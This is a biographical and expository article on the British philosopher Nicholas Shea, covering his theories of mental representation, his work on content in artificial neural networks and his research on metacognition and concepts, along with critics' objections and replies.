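# Nicholas Shea: career and work on mental representation, concepts and artificial neural networks

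## From mathematics and law to philosophy at Oxford, up to 2012

Nicholas Shea is a British philosopher of mind and cognitive science, and Professor of Philosophy at the Institute of Philosophy in the University of London's School of Advanced Study. He became a Fellow of the British Academy in 2026, according to the Academy's *Professor Nicholas Shea FBA*. He mainly studies mental representation, which is how a state inside a brain or a machine can be about something outside it, and so can be right or wrong. Neuroscientists routinely write that a group of cells represents the direction of a moving object, and machine-learning researchers write that part of a network represents a dog's ear. Both fields rely on such statements in their explanations, but philosophers don't agree on what makes them true. Shea has worked on that question for more than two decades, most fully in his 2018 book *Representation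 in Cognitive Science*.

### Education, the law and the Oxford posts

Shea came to philosophy from mathematics and law. He took a mathematics degree at Oxford, worked briefly as an intellectual property barrister, and completed an MA at Birkbeck and a PhD at King's College London, according to the author biography in Alibris' *Nicholas Shea*. His University of Oxford faculty page, *Nicholas Shea*, describes the legal work as litigation.

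Shea's doctoral thesis, *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, dates from 2003, the year on its title page. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists it under 2008. The later year comes from the thesis's repository record. A member of staff at the School of Advanced Study uploaded the file in February 2008, and the record gives the upload date as the date of publication.

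After his doctorate, Shea held a postdoctoral post and then a senior research fellowship at Oxford before returning to King's. He still gave Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy as his address in August 2012. During these years he published both alone and with experimental scientists. The University of Oxford page lists a 2008 paper with Kristine Krug and Philippe Tobler on decision making, a 2010 paper with the psychologist Cecilia Heyes on animal memory and consciousness, and a 2012 paper, with Shea as joint first author, on the use of computational models in studies of cognitive control.

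### What gives an internal state its content

When something small and dark moves across a frog's field of view, the frog shoots out its tongue. Some state of the frog's nervous system triggers the snap. If that state is about something, it is a representation. Its content is how the world has to be for the state to be correct, perhaps that there is a fly in front of the frog. Its vehicle is the physical thing that carries the content, here a pattern of firing in nerve cells. The frog also snaps at a pellet that an experimenter flicks past. This seems like a mistake, but something other than the firing has to make it one, because the cells fire for pellets much as they do for flies.

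A road sign or a fuel gauge gets its meaning from the people who make and read it. Nobody reads the frog's nerve cells, and putting an interpreter inside the frog would not solve the problem, because the interpreter's own states would need contents too. Shea therefore asked for a theory that derives content from facts that do not themselves involve meaning, such as those the natural sciences deal with.

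Correlation alone is not enough to determine what a state represents. The frog's state correlates with flies, but where there are pellets, it also correlates with pellets. If a state represented whatever triggered it, the frog could never be wrong.

Teleosemantics, the family of theories in which Shea's work belongs, brings in functions. Its proponents usually understand the function of an item as what natural selection, or some similar process, selected it for, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains. The American philosopher Ruth Millikan gave the theory its best-known form in 1984. She separated the producer of a representation from its consumer, the system that responds to it, and let the consumer settle the content. David Papineau's chapter *Teleosemantics* illustrates the idea with monkeys that run into trees on hearing one alarm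 call, look up at another and look down at a third. The first call means a leopard because running into a tree is the right thing to do about leopards. In the frog, the consumer is the machinery that moves the tongue. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors when it delivered food, so the content is roughly that there is food there, and the pellet makes it false. (Whether the content is "food", "fly" or "small dark thing" is a dispute that teleosemantics has never quite shaken off.)

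Shea criticized this theory as a supporter who knew it well. In 2002 he published an article with Papineau on one of Millikan's books, and his first book, *On Millikan*, followed in 2004.

*Consumers need information*, published in September 2007, starts from the scientific practice of explaining why a behaviour helped an organism survive and reproduce by pointing out that a true representation caused the behaviour. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, a theory of content ought to vindicate that practice if it can, and teleosemantics cannot do so for simple organisms. The problem is a threat of circularity, which Peter Godfrey-Smith had raised briefly in 1996. Suppose a bee follows another bee's dance and finds nectar, and someone explains that it succeeded because the dance was true. On Millikan's theory, the dance is true when the condition under which such flights have performed their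 function is met. Substituting that definition turns the explanation into the claim that the flight succeeded because the condition for its success was met.

Shea's remedy was to add a condition on the input side. A simple representation must also carry correlational information, meaning that its presence makes the condition it represents more likely. He later used the bees in *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation* (2012) to show how the two requirements fit together. The outgoing bees are the consumer, and their flight serves its function only if there is nectar at a certain distance and direction. The incoming bees produce dances that vary with where the nectar is. The truth of a dance then helps explain why the flight succeeds. The dance sends the bee to a place, and because dances correlate with the location of nectar, it is no accident that there is nectar there.

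Millikan replied in the same issue of the journal, thanking Shea for the chance to clarify two points. The first, which she thought the literature had overlooked, was the general form of explanations that appeal to representations. The second, which she thought she had put confusingly herself, was the kind of information involved. She held that simple systems do use natural information, but of a kind she called "locally recurrent", and that Shea's notion of correlation was the wrong one for describing it. She also denied Shea's main claim, holding that the truth of the representations behind successful behaviour can explain it without any mention of information.

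Her view has some merit. "There was nectar where the bee flew" is an informative explanation of why the bee got fed, even if a theorist also uses nectar to define what the dance means. But it doesn't explain why the bee flew to that spot rather than to one of the many empty ones, which Shea's condition helps explain. Both philosophers accept that such systems use information, but they disagree about whether it belongs in the definition of content. On Shea's version, a state that correlates with nothing has no content, however well its consumer would do if the right condition happened to hold. Shea kept correlational information in his 2018 theory.

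### Vehicles in a trained network

Unlike with dances and alarm calls, it is not obvious which thing carries the content in an artificial neural network. In *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, Shea (2007) asked theorists to be explicit about this. "Connectionist" was then the usual term for networks of simple connected units. The second chapter of his thesis gives the argument at length.

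It concerns networks that sort samples into classes. The input layer receives numbers that code a sample, activity passes through one or more hidden layers, and one node of the output layer switches on to give the answer. Training adjusts the weights, which are the strengths of the connections, until the network gets most of the training samples right. A sceptic may hold that there is nothing more to understand, because the network has enough spare capacity to fit its data and the weights describe its workings completely. Shea called this the charge of brute associationism. He replied that trained networks often correctly classify samples outside the training set, which mere fitting would not explain.

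A list of weights is too particular to clear it up. Two networks with the same layout and training samples usually end up with quite different weights, depending on their random starting values and the order of the samples. Shea wanted a description that left out such detail but still identified the mechanism, applied to other networks trained on the same problem, and helped explain success on new samples.

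Researchers commonly treated each hidden node as a vehicle of content and looked for what the samples that activated it shared. This tended to produce long, disjunctive contents unlike anything in ordinary thought. It also made content fragile, because adding or removing one node changed the content of every pattern in the layer.

Shea took the whole layer instead. If a hidden layer has *n* nodes, each pattern of activity across it is a point in a space of *n* dimensions, one for each node. Run the training samples through the finished network, plot a point for every sample that it classifies correctly, and the points often gather into clusters. Those clusters, he proposed, are the vehicles. He compared them with the voltages in a digital computer, where engineers treat everything below a threshold as 0 and everything above it as 1, and forget the exact figure. (He admitted that the comparison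 is inexact, because a point's position within its cluster can matter to later processing.)

Shea gave a reason to look for the vehicles of representation in clusters of activity patterns, rather than in groupings that are harder for a human to spot. Each pattern is multiplied by the weights leading out of its layer to give the input to the next. Those weights are fixed after training, so patterns that lie close together produce similar signals. Shea argued that closeness is the only relation between patterns that the architecture itself turns into similar treatment, whatever the weights. This seems right, but particular weights can also produce similar signals from distant patterns, by being insensitive to the difference between them, and Shea allowed that a network must sometimes draw scattered patterns together. His argument therefore supports looking at clusters but does not prove that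 there are no other vehicles.

So far the clusters are only a convenient description. The reason for giving them content comes from how the network handles new samples. Modellers had found that a new sample often produces activity inside an existing cluster. The network then processes it as it did the training samples in that cluster and gives the right answer. This is unlikely to be luck, and Shea argued that the input codes alone cannot explain it, since the new sample's code differs from every code in the training set. The new sample must share with the old ones some property of the samples themselves that matters to the task, and the cluster must track that property.

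The step about input codes is the most open to challenge, since two different codes can still be alike. Their likeness explains why the network gives the same answer again, but not why the answer is correct, because that depends on what the sample is really like. A sceptic who says the likeness is all the network needs therefore leaves the correctness unexplained.

Under the resulting rule for assigning content, a cluster represents that the current sample has the property that the cluster's samples share, that distinguishes them from samples in other clusters, and that is causally or constitutively relevant to the output classes. Shea's standard example was NETtalk, a 1987 network by Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg that assigned speech sounds to written text. The designers trained it only to pick out individual sounds, yet its hidden layer came to separate vowels from consonants.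 Under the rule, one broad group of patterns represents "vowel" and the other "consonant". If a new consonant lands among the vowels, the hidden layer misrepresents it, and the output will usually be wrong too, although a second mistake can cancel the first.

The same scheme applies to failures. Shea retold a story about a network trained to find camouflaged tanks in photographs, though the researchers never published it themselves. The network did well on the first batch of photographs and very badly on the next. In the first batch, all the pictures with tanks were taken in the morning and all those without tanks in the afternoon, and the network had become sensitive to the light. Explaining the error requires saying which property the network was tracking.

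The proposal also contributed to an ongoing dispute. Paul Churchland had argued that the content of a point in such a space depends partly on its relations to other points. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore had replied that measured similarities between networks are no evidence that their contents are similar. On Shea's account, two networks with different weights, and even different numbers of nodes, can have clusters with the same contents, because the properties of the samples determine those contents.

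The rule needs a distinction between real properties and gerrymandered ones such as "red or blue or green or yellow", which Shea borrowed from metaphysics without defending a particular version. A more serious problem is that the hidden layer gets its contents from the output layer, which gets its own from the people who built and trained the network, so the contents still depend on an interpreter. Shea acknowledged this and suggested that in an animal, functions that come from evolution could replace the modeller's intentions, which connects his argument about vehicles back to teleosemantics.

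Shea wrote that how often real networks meet his conditions was an empirical question. Some later evidence is encouraging. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) reports cluster analyses of hidden activity in an image classifier and in the small language model GPT-2, both far larger than anything Shea discussed. Most of the clusters had a single meaning, such as a type of animal in the image classifier or a specific emotional state in GPT-2. But Shea's rule also requires that the shared property matter to the output the network is producing.

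### Genes and other inheritance systems

From 2007 Shea applied the same framework to biology. Female purple-throated caribs, a species of hummingbird, grow a long curved bill that fits the long curved flowers of one plant. A female grows this bill even if she has no contact with the flowers while she develops, so the information about their shape must come from somewhere else. Shea located it in the genes. Almost anything that affects development correlates with its outcome, so correlation alone does not show that genes represent anything. He argued that genes have content in a stronger sense because natural selection has shaped the whole DNA system to pass traits down the generations. The genes in the fertilised egg are the representations, and the long, indirect process of development is their consumer. Such a representation can be false. If selection favoured a gene because the climate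 was warm, and the climate has since turned cold, development still produces a body suited to warmth, which harms the animal.

In *Inherited representations are read in development*, Shea (2013) responded to the objection that this account only redescribes natural selection. He argued that an individual organism's developmental mechanisms draw on both genetic representations and environmental cues, and that in some cases selection appears to have acted between individuals that rely on the two sources to different degrees. To explain the balance between these sources, a biologist has to treat genes and cues as rival sources of information about the same thing.

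Shea extended the idea to culture, where the evidence is thinner. In experiments with a transparent puzzle box, chimpanzees skip the steps that plainly do nothing and go straight for the reward, while human children tend to copy every step. Copying every step can help when a practice, such as a method of preparing food, has benefits too slow or irregular for anyone to notice. Families that copy faithfully will keep such a method, and if it helps them survive, it will spread. A child who learns it then relies on information that no individual ever worked out. Shea concluded that "innate" is a poor word for human abilities, since a trait of this kind is learnt, yet fits the world because of selection. He proposed the term "inherited representation" instead. He left open whether such copying amounts to an inheritance system in humans.

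## A theory of representation: King's College London and the 2018 book

In 2012 Shea moved from Oxford back to King's College London. From January 2015 he held a fellowship there, funded by the Arts and Humanities Research Council, a British public funder, for a project called "Meaning for the Brain and Meaning for the Person". Neuroscientists had by then described in detail some of the calculations that the brain performs on its own states, such as those the visual system uses to work out an object's shape from light and shadow. These states are subpersonal, meaning that they belong to processes inside a person, who cannot report them. Philosophers had tended to reject theories of meaning built on these cases because the theories did not seem to fit conscious thoughts, beliefs and decisions. Shea proposed that the two kinds of state might need different theories.

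UKRI's funding record, *Meaning for the Brain and Meaning for the Person*, lists an award of £165,815 for 12 January 2015 to 30 August 2016 and a transfer of £44,713 for 31 August 2016 to 27 August 2017, a total of £210,528. The record now lists both awards under the University of London, where Shea works today, although the plans it describes centre on King's. Two University of London project pages give dates that differ from UKRI's and from each other. In 2017 Shea spent a week going through a draft book, then titled *Representation in the Brain*, chapter by chapter with eight graduate students. He later dropped that title as too narrow, because the same questions arise where nobody knows how the brain realises the states involved.

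### Task functions

Shea (2018), *Representation in Cognitive Science*, sets out varitel semantics, named after the variety of functions and relations that can give rise to content. The theory covers only subpersonal representations, not beliefs, desires or conscious states. Philosophers had usually tested theories of content against their intuitions about what a state represents, but those intuitions conflicted, and Shea saw no reason to trust them about a state in early visual processing. He argued instead that a theory of content should show why knowing what a system's states represent gives a better explanation of its behaviour than one could give otherwise. One could say that a rifle's firing pin represents that someone has pulled the trigger, but this doesn't improve the explanation, because the chain of causes from finger to bullet already explains the shot.

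On this view, contents help explain how a system brings about certain results in the world. Shea calls such a result a task function and sets two conditions on it. The system must produce the result robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in a range of relevant external conditions. Some process must also have stabilised the result, so that its past effects help explain why the system produces it now. This process can be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the result's direct contribution to keeping an individual organism alive. Deliberate design can take the place of stabilisation, but the function then depends on the designer's intentions, so design cannot be the ultimate source of content.

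Shea listed the processes separately because a general formula would cover too many things. A small rock may stay put on a river bed because it holds a larger one in place, but nobody would want to say it has a task. The bacterium *E. coli* is a better candidate. It swims in a straight line until it detects a rising concentration of a harmful chemical, then tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. This takes it away from danger often enough to help keep that bacterium alive, along with its disposition to tumble.

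Counting individual survival and learning matters in a thought experiment that has long troubled teleosemantics. Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact copy of a macaque, which reaches for grapes and eats them. Another macaque, also formed by chance, always reaches 15 degrees to the right of any grape. Shea holds that when they are created, neither animal is getting anything right or wrong, so neither has any representations. Once the first has eaten a few grapes, reaching for them has helped keep it alive and train it, and the animal begins to have task functions. On a theory that relies on evolutionary history alone, it would never have any. Shea's account still has the odd result that two physically identical monkeys could differ in whether they represent a grape. Shea accepts this, and argues that a newly made monkey has no successes yet for content to explain.

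### From relations to content

A representational system performs its task functions by using relations between its internal states and the world. Shea discusses two such relations, correlation and structural correspondence.

One thing's being in state F carries correlational information about another's being in state G if F changes the probability of G, so that P(G | F) ≠ P(G). A system can exploit the correlation only if F raises that probability throughout some region, or lowers it throughout, for a single underlying reason. Otherwise, what worked in old cases would work in new ones only by accident.

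Structural correspondence is the kind of relation a map has to a landscape. It requires a mapping from vehicles to things in the world such that a relation V holds between two vehicles exactly when a relation H holds between the things they map to. This condition is far too easy to satisfy. Under some mapping, the pebbles scattered on Horse Guards Parade in London correspond to the towns and rivers of India. Shea therefore adds that the system's processing must be systematically sensitive to V, and that H must matter to the system's task functions.

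But most internal states stand in many relations of these kinds at once. Under Shea's rule, a state's content comes from the relation that plays an *unmediated* role in explaining how the system performs its task functions by running its internal algorithm. The frog's cells correlate with small dark things, which helps explain why frogs with such cells survived, but only given the further fact that small dark things are usually food. The correlation with nutritious flying objects explains the frogs' survival without that extra step, so the cells represent nutritious flying objects. Unlike Millikan's theory, the rule gives no special role to a consumer. This is an advantage when studying brains, where areas feed into one another in loops and it is often very hard to identify a single consumer for each state.

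Shea uses an imaginary machine to show how misrepresentation arises. The machine moves along a line and stops at a charging point. One internal register, *r*, varies with the machine's position. Another, *t*, was fixed when the machine first recharged. The machine computes the difference, δ = t − r, and uses it to drive the wheels until δ reaches zero. By the rule, *r* represents the machine's position, *t* the location of the power source, and δ the distance still to go. If a lamp lights the bench from one end, *r* also correlates with brightness, but that correlation explains the machine's arrival only because brightness varies with position. If noise disturbs *r* and the machine stops in the wrong place, *r* has misrepresented the position, and this explains the failure. The machine's history is essential because, without the past recharging, nothing would make the new stopping place a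 failure rather than a new destination.

### Red dots, green dots and a macaque

Shea took a real case of correlation from an experiment on macaques that Mante and colleagues published in 2013. The monkeys watched moving red and green dots. A yellow square or a blue cross on the screen indicated whether colour or motion would count on that trial. On motion trials, a monkey earned juice by moving its eyes in the direction most of the dots were moving, and on colour trials by looking at a circle of the majority colour. Neural recordings and modelling suggested that a network in the prefrontal cortex gathers evidence about both colour and motion on every trial, and that the cue selects which of the two drives the choice.

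Getting juice is a task function because learning has stabilised it and the monkeys achieve it across many different displays. Correlations with the dots explain this success directly. Activity along one dimension of the network represents the majority colour, activity along another represents the main direction of motion, and a separate state represents which of the two will earn a reward. The same activity also correlates with signals in the monkey's sensory cortex, but using those signals to explain how the monkeys get juice would also require an account of how the signals relate to the dots. Combining the cue and the dots into a single state would hide how the monkey reaches its choice.

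If the network registers leftward motion when most dots are moving right, it misrepresents them, and on a motion trial the monkey looks the wrong way and gets no reward. On a colour trial the same error would have little or no effect on the choice, but it would still be an error, since Shea assigns the motion content on both kinds of trial. The rule leaves open whether the content is "most of the dots are red" or "the middle of the screen is mostly red". Shea thinks a theory should leave this open, because nothing in the task depends on the difference.

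Daniel Burnston, in *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, accepts task functions and exploitable relations but doubts that brain areas like this one divide into distinct parts with distinct contents. Single prefrontal cells often respond to several features of a task, and clear patterns emerge only when researchers analyse the whole population. Burnston would treat trajectories through the space of possible population activity as the representations. This seems a fair warning about where to look for vehicles, but a weaker objection to the rule for content. Shea already describes colour and motion as two dimensions of one network's activity, and in his 2007 work on artificial networks he had placed vehicles in such a space.

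### Place cells and the rat's route to food

Shea's main example of structural correspondence comes from the rat hippocampus. A place cell is a neuron that fires when the rat is in a particular location. This correlation alone would not make an array of such cells a map, but cells for neighbouring places also tend to activate one another. When the rat is resting or about to set off, its place cells fire in sequences that correspond to routes, including routes to places where it has found food before. Shea interprets the evidence as showing that the rat uses these sequences to plan. He simplifies this to a process that tries out several sequences leading to the food and picks the shortest.

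If that is right, the rat uses co-activation as a proxy for distance. Later processing is sensitive to which cells activate which, but not to their location in the tissue, and distance matters to an animal looking for a short route to food. The correspondence between co-activation and distance helps explain how the rat reaches the food from many starting points, and how learning stabilised this behaviour. By Shea's rule, the co-activation of two cells therefore represents that their places are close together. If two cells came to activate each other although their places were far apart, the rat would misrepresent the layout and might choose a poor route.

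Vervet monkeys' alarm calls are a contrasting case. The monkeys have separate calls for eagles, leopards and snakes, and one could rank the calls by how high off the ground each predator is usually found. But the monkeys do not compare the calls with one another, so no relation between the calls represents height.

### Egan on the theorist's interests

Frances Egan's *Content is pragmatic* (2020) admired much of this but argued that the theory reaches determinate content only with help from the theorist. The frog's cells fire in response to a fly, a small dark moving thing and a nutritious flying object. These occur together in the frog's normal surroundings, and Egan held that the frog exploits each correlation equally. The explanation that mentions food is simpler once one describes the task as getting nutrients. But the preference for simple explanations comes from the people who give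 them, and a theory that sets out to derive content from natural facts cannot rely on it.

Shea replied in the same journal that Egan's examples concern what makes the cells fire, whereas the rule concerns what caused the whole pattern of behaviour to become stable. Catching a fly helps a frog survive because the fly is nourishing, not because it is black. Similarly, scales tip because of an object's mass, even though mass and volume may go together in everyday objects.

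This reply succeeds against "small dark thing", but it does not settle whether the content is "fly" or "flying nutritious object", and Shea concedes that the causal facts may leave that open. Egan had asked for a definite answer, and by that standard the theory falls short. The reply is also less decisive for states in the middle of a long computation. There, the conditions that the contents pick out must jointly make the stabilising condition more likely, in step with the processing. Shea calls this a demanding constraint, but he does not show that only one assignment of contents can meet it.

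Egan's other objection was that explanations in cognitive science do not need content. A scientist can explain an animal's success by reporting that one internal structure correlates with some condition in the world and that another correlates with an outcome. For Egan, saying that the first structure *represents* the condition is a convenient shorthand. Shea had anticipated this objection in the book and called it a dispute over a label, since the critic accepts all the facts that Shea identifies with content. Egan denied that the dispute was merely verbal.

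Shea later replied that correlations alone do not explain why some of the outcomes that an animal reliably produces count as successes. The explanation also needs the history of stabilisation and the fit with an algorithm. That is correct, but Egan could cite those facts too without using the word "represents". The reply therefore shows that her shorthand stands for more than correlation, but not that it is anything other than shorthand. In a review of *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Daniel Calder and Jonny Lee were similarly "somewhat unconvinced" that the theory alone secures realism about representation. Egan has since defended her position at book length, combining realism about vehicles with a pragmatic view of content, as Mace and Roskies describe in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*.

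### Rupert, Camp and Krakauer

Robert Rupert (2021), in *Representation in Cognitive Science: Content without Function*, questioned whether success is what cognitive scientists want to explain. He argued that they look for departures from what chance would predict, many of which have little to do with success. For example, people who have seen the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it become more likely to write "lamp" when asked to name furniture. Other examples are a person throwing a broken can-opener across the room in frustration and a patient believing that he is dead. Explanations of such behaviour may well mention representations, but it is hard to say what would count as success in these cases.

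Shea (2021), in a reply also titled *Representation in Cognitive Science*, agreed that much of the field does not explicitly set out to explain success and failure. He wrote that he had asked which behaviours count as successes, while Rupert was asking which behaviours the field studies. He argued that delusions fit the theory well, because a delusion is a misrepresentation that helps explain why a patient's life goes badly, and that priming between words such as "stamp" and "lamp" depends on properties of the vehicles rather than on their contents. He added that "success" does not imply approval, since even a stabbing can be successful.

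That deals with several of Rupert's examples, but it is less helpful for poems or notebook doodles, where Rupert saw no clear route from biological functions to what the states behind them represent. Shea can set many such cases aside as personal-level, but Rupert also argued that scientific modelling makes no use of the division between personal and subpersonal. Shea offered no argument that content works differently at the personal level, saying only that even the simpler cases were hard enough.

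Elisabeth Camp pressed Shea on what makes something a structural representation. As Shea reports it, Camp described three ways in which a rat might use its place cells. It might keep a list of pairs of places it has travelled between, like a set of short sentences. It might run through separate chains of co-activated cells and compare how long they take. Alternatively, activity might spread across the whole array at once, so that a single structure represents the spatial relations of much of the rat's surroundings. Shea conceded that a list would not support his claim that co-activation represents closeness, although much of the evidence he had cited is compatible with a list. The chains would be structural representations, but only the spreading activity would count as a "cognitive map". Distinguishing these cases even strengthens Shea's definition of structural representation, but it is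 now less clear than the book suggested that the hippocampus satisfies it.

John Krakauer, who studies motor control, raised doubts about the same example. He saw little evidence that the offline firing causes the rat's choice of route, and Shea agreed that the evidence was not conclusive. Krakauer's main complaint was that Shea's conditions for representation let in systems that are too simple, whose behaviour one can explain without mentioning representations. He thought a system has representations only if it works with some kind of model that it can use independently of current input.

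Shea answered that needing representations to explain a system is evidence that the system has them, but is not what makes it have them. Physicists need general relativity to explain Mercury's orbit but not a cannonball's path, yet the structures the theory describes exist on Earth too. He also pointed out that his conditions do exclude some capable systems. A frog whose brain has been destroyed in an experiment can still wipe irritants off various parts of its body. If it does so through a collection of direct reflexes, it achieves a robust result without representing anything.

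The distinction is sound, but it limits Shea's argument for his theory. He had recommended the theory on the ground that contents improve explanations, and he now grants that in some simple systems they add little or nothing. This is consistent with the book, which requires only that content be useful in general. Still, someone who wants to reserve the word "representation" for a more sophisticated achievement, as Krakauer does, can accept all of Shea's facts and continue to do so.

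### The Lakatos Award

The book won the 2020 Lakatos Award, given in memory of the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who taught at the London School of Economics (LSE). A committee independent of LSE's philosophy department chooses the winner on the advice of anonymous selectors. In LSE's announcement, the selectors called the book "a landmark study" and praised how it combines abstract argument with case studies from cognitive science. They judged it a major advance in explaining content in natural terms, and credited Shea with a command of both the science and the large philosophical literature.

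Shea gave the award lecture, "Making Good Decisions with a Very Human Brain", at the school on 9 March 2023. According to the programme in LSE's *Workshop*, it followed a day of talks on how conceptual thought works with imagination and simulation in reasoning and planning. Camp gave the last of these talks.

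## Metacognition and concepts at the Institute of Philosophy, from 2016

Shea moved from King's to the Institute of Philosophy around the start of September 2016. A paper published on 9 May that year still lists King's as Shea's address, and the Institute began hosting his next large grant on 1 September, according to the University of London. The grant, a Consolidator Grant from the European Research Council (no. 681422), funded a project called "Metacognition of Concepts". Metacognition means monitoring or judging one's own mental processes, as when someone feels sure of an answer. A concept is a reusable element of deliberate thought, such as BIRD, which can combine with others to form the thought that birds fly. Shea wanted to know whether people also monitor their concepts, sensing that some are better tools for thinking than others. The proposal's example was that most people feel GENE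 is a better concept than MEME.

The university lists August 2022 as the end of the project, but the final report on *Metacognition of Concepts* in CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, covers the period to 31 May 2023. Shea's main co-authors on the experiments were the philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn and Joulia Smortchkova, then at Oxford, and the psychologists Sapphira Thorne and James Hampton at City, University of London. The reported results include experiments on how people judge their concepts, a model of how confidence attaches to conscious thoughts, and work on how concepts spread and change within a culture. Parts of this work grew out of Shea's earlier papers with Cecilia Heyes and the neuroscientist Chris Frith.

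### From monkeys' memories to shared confidence

Shea and Heyes (2010) asked what behaviour could show that an animal is conscious. They began with a 2001 experiment by Robert Hampton on rhesus macaques. A monkey saw a sample image and, after a delay, had to pick out its match. On some trials it could decline the test and take a less attractive reward. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole* reports that the monkeys declined more often after long delays, when their memories were worse, and did well on the tests they chose to take. At least one monkey seemed able to predict whether it would remember.

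But a monkey could learn to decline whenever some internal signal was weak, much as it could learn to respond to a light. Shea and Heyes argued that better evidence would come from an animal that could use information about a past stimulus to guide a range of behaviours. They proposed testing whether success on one memory-monitoring task transfers to new ones. Success on the new tasks would rule out a habit tied to one task, but it would not persuade someone who doubts that flexible use of information goes with consciousness in other species.

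By 2014 Shea, Heyes and Frith thought that simple metacognition was widespread. In *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition* (2014), Shea, Boldt and colleagues gave the example of a group of neurons whose average firing rate represents the length of a line. How much the firing rates vary between neurons carries information about how reliable that representation is. If the brain uses this information to adjust how much influence the representation has, that counts as metacognition, and it need not involve consciousness. This raises the question of why humans also have conscious feelings of confidence that they can report.

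Their answer was that these feelings help people work together. One person's brain can learn from its own reliability signals but has no access to anyone else's. If two hunters are after the same rabbit, it helps if one can tell the other that he is confident he knows where it is. In experiments, pairs of people made better joint judgements about what they saw when they told each other how confident they were. This shows that reportable confidence is useful between people. The stronger claim that it evolved for this purpose needs further evidence, because the same feelings also help a person working alone.

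### "Type Zero" cognition and learning without awareness

Skilled athletes often do worse when they attend to their movements, yet people solving reasoning problems often do better when they stop and think. In *Dual-process theories and consciousness*, Shea and Frith (2016) argued that these seemingly conflicting findings about whether consciousness helps people get things right concern two different distinctions: whether a representation is conscious, and whether the process that works on it is deliberate or automatic. Psychologists often contrast fast, automatic "type 1" thinking with slow, deliberate "type 2" thinking, but both usually start from something conscious, such as a question on a page. Shea and Frith called automatic processing of representations that are not conscious "type 0".

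Their examples included the rapid corrections people make while reaching for something. In one experiment, people looked at a hollow mask of a face, which appears to bulge outwards, and misjudged the position of small targets on it. But when they reached for the targets quickly, their hands went to the right place. Shea and Frith suggested that type 0 processing can be very accurate, but only with the narrow range of information it has learnt to use. Consciousness makes it easier to combine information from areas that a person has not previously connected. They did not claim that any task strictly requires consciousness. They compared its role to that of putting books in order on a shelf, which makes many searches easier although one could find any book without it.

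*Learning Rapidly about the Relevance of Visual Cues Requires Conscious Awareness* (Travers, Frith and Shea, 2017) tested whether people can quickly learn how useful a visual cue is without consciously seeing it. Twenty-eight people pressed a left or right button as soon as a target appeared on that side of a screen. Before each target, an arrow pointed left or right. In one block of 100 trials it pointed to the correct side 75% of the time, and in another 25% of the time. Each person did both blocks with arrows that stayed on the screen for 400 milliseconds, and both again with arrows that lasted 33 milliseconds before a pattern covered them. Afterwards, people guessed the direction of the brief arrows correctly 50% of the time, no better than chance.

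Both kinds of arrow affected how fast people responded. With visible arrows, the effect was clear when most arrows were right and disappeared when most were wrong, so people had learnt how far to trust them. With hidden arrows, the effect was about the same whether most were right or wrong. The data were 3.3 times as likely if people had not learnt how far to trust the hidden arrows as if they had, which is moderate evidence that they had not.

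In a second experiment, another 28 people moved their eyes to the target. Half saw visible arrows and half saw arrows hidden after about 50 milliseconds, and the arrows were right 50%, 69% or 88% of the time in different blocks. Again, only people with visible arrows adjusted to how reliable they were, and the evidence against learning from the hidden ones was stronger, at 21.6 to 1. But the hidden arrows were not fully hidden, since people identified their direction 65% of the time. Travers and colleagues replied that any glimpses should have made learning more likely, so its absence strengthens the result. This answers the worry about glimpses well, but the hidden arrows were also a weaker signal. They lasted an eighth as long or less, and in the second experiment they had a smaller initial effect on speed. Some of the difference may therefore come from the strength of the signal rather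 than awareness. The experimenters also allowed that unconscious learning might happen more slowly, or in other tasks.

### Why a global workspace might need confidence

According to global workspace theory, a representation becomes conscious when it enters a limited store that makes it available to many mental systems at once, including those for reasoning, planning and speech. Rival theories tie consciousness to metacognition. In *The Global Workspace Needs Metacognition* (2019), Shea and Frith argued that the two approaches are compatible, because whatever enters the workspace comes with a confidence rating.

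Shea and Frith started from the workspace's function, which is to bring together information from very different systems so that a person can compare it and reach a decision. When pieces of information conflict, the best way to combine them is to give more weight to the more reliable ones. The brain does this automatically with sight and touch. Suppose the width of a block is 50 mm according to sight and 56 mm according to touch, and the touch signal has twice the variance. Weighting each signal by its precision, 1/σ², gives sight twice the weight of touch, so the combined estimate is (2 × 50 + 56)/3 = 52 mm. Without some measure of reliability, the brain could do no better than average the two, which gives 53 mm. They argued that the same problem arises in the workspace, so one should expect the same solution there.

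Their example from the workspace is deciding whether to shake someone's hand. The system that controls reaching might report that the hand is within easy reach, while the system for understanding other people reports that this person would not expect a handshake. If the second report is only a guess, it may be worth offering a hand anyway. If the second report has high confidence, it is better not to. Confidence only indicates how far to trust each report. The decision also has to take into account how much an awkward moment would matter, which is a question of value.

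Experiments offer some support for Shea and Frith's hypothesis that items in the workspace always carry a confidence rating. Manipulating items in working memory makes people worse at judging their own accuracy on an unrelated visual task, while simply holding the items in mind does not, as one would expect if confidence takes up space in the workspace. About 100 milliseconds after a mistake, the brain also produces an electrical error signal, even when nobody has asked for a confidence rating, provided the person consciously saw the stimulus. Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues had treated the fact that people often misjudge their own accuracy as a sign that confidence and global availability can occur separately. Shea and Frith answered that an inaccurate rating is still a rating, which seems right. But they accept that a system could reason without tracking reliability, only less well. Their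 functional argument therefore makes the hypothesis plausible, but the claim that items always carry a rating depends on experiments that have so far covered a limited set of tasks.

### Learning from others how to read one's own mind

In *Knowing Ourselves Together* (2020), Heyes, Bang and colleagues, including Shea and Frith, proposed that people largely learn conscious, reportable metacognition from one another. Many researchers had assumed that it came from genetic evolution and a person's own experience. On this account, people have to learn to tell uncertainty apart from similar feelings such as fear, to work out what a feeling of ease or difficulty means, and to express confidence in a way that others understand.

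The second of these has the most direct experimental support. People tend to judge a statement true when it is easy to process. When experimenters made the false statements the easy ones, participants began to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. Schools can teach something similar by telling pupils to reread a question that looks too easy. In another experiment, giving people feedback on their confidence in a visual task also made their confidence match their accuracy more closely in a memory task.

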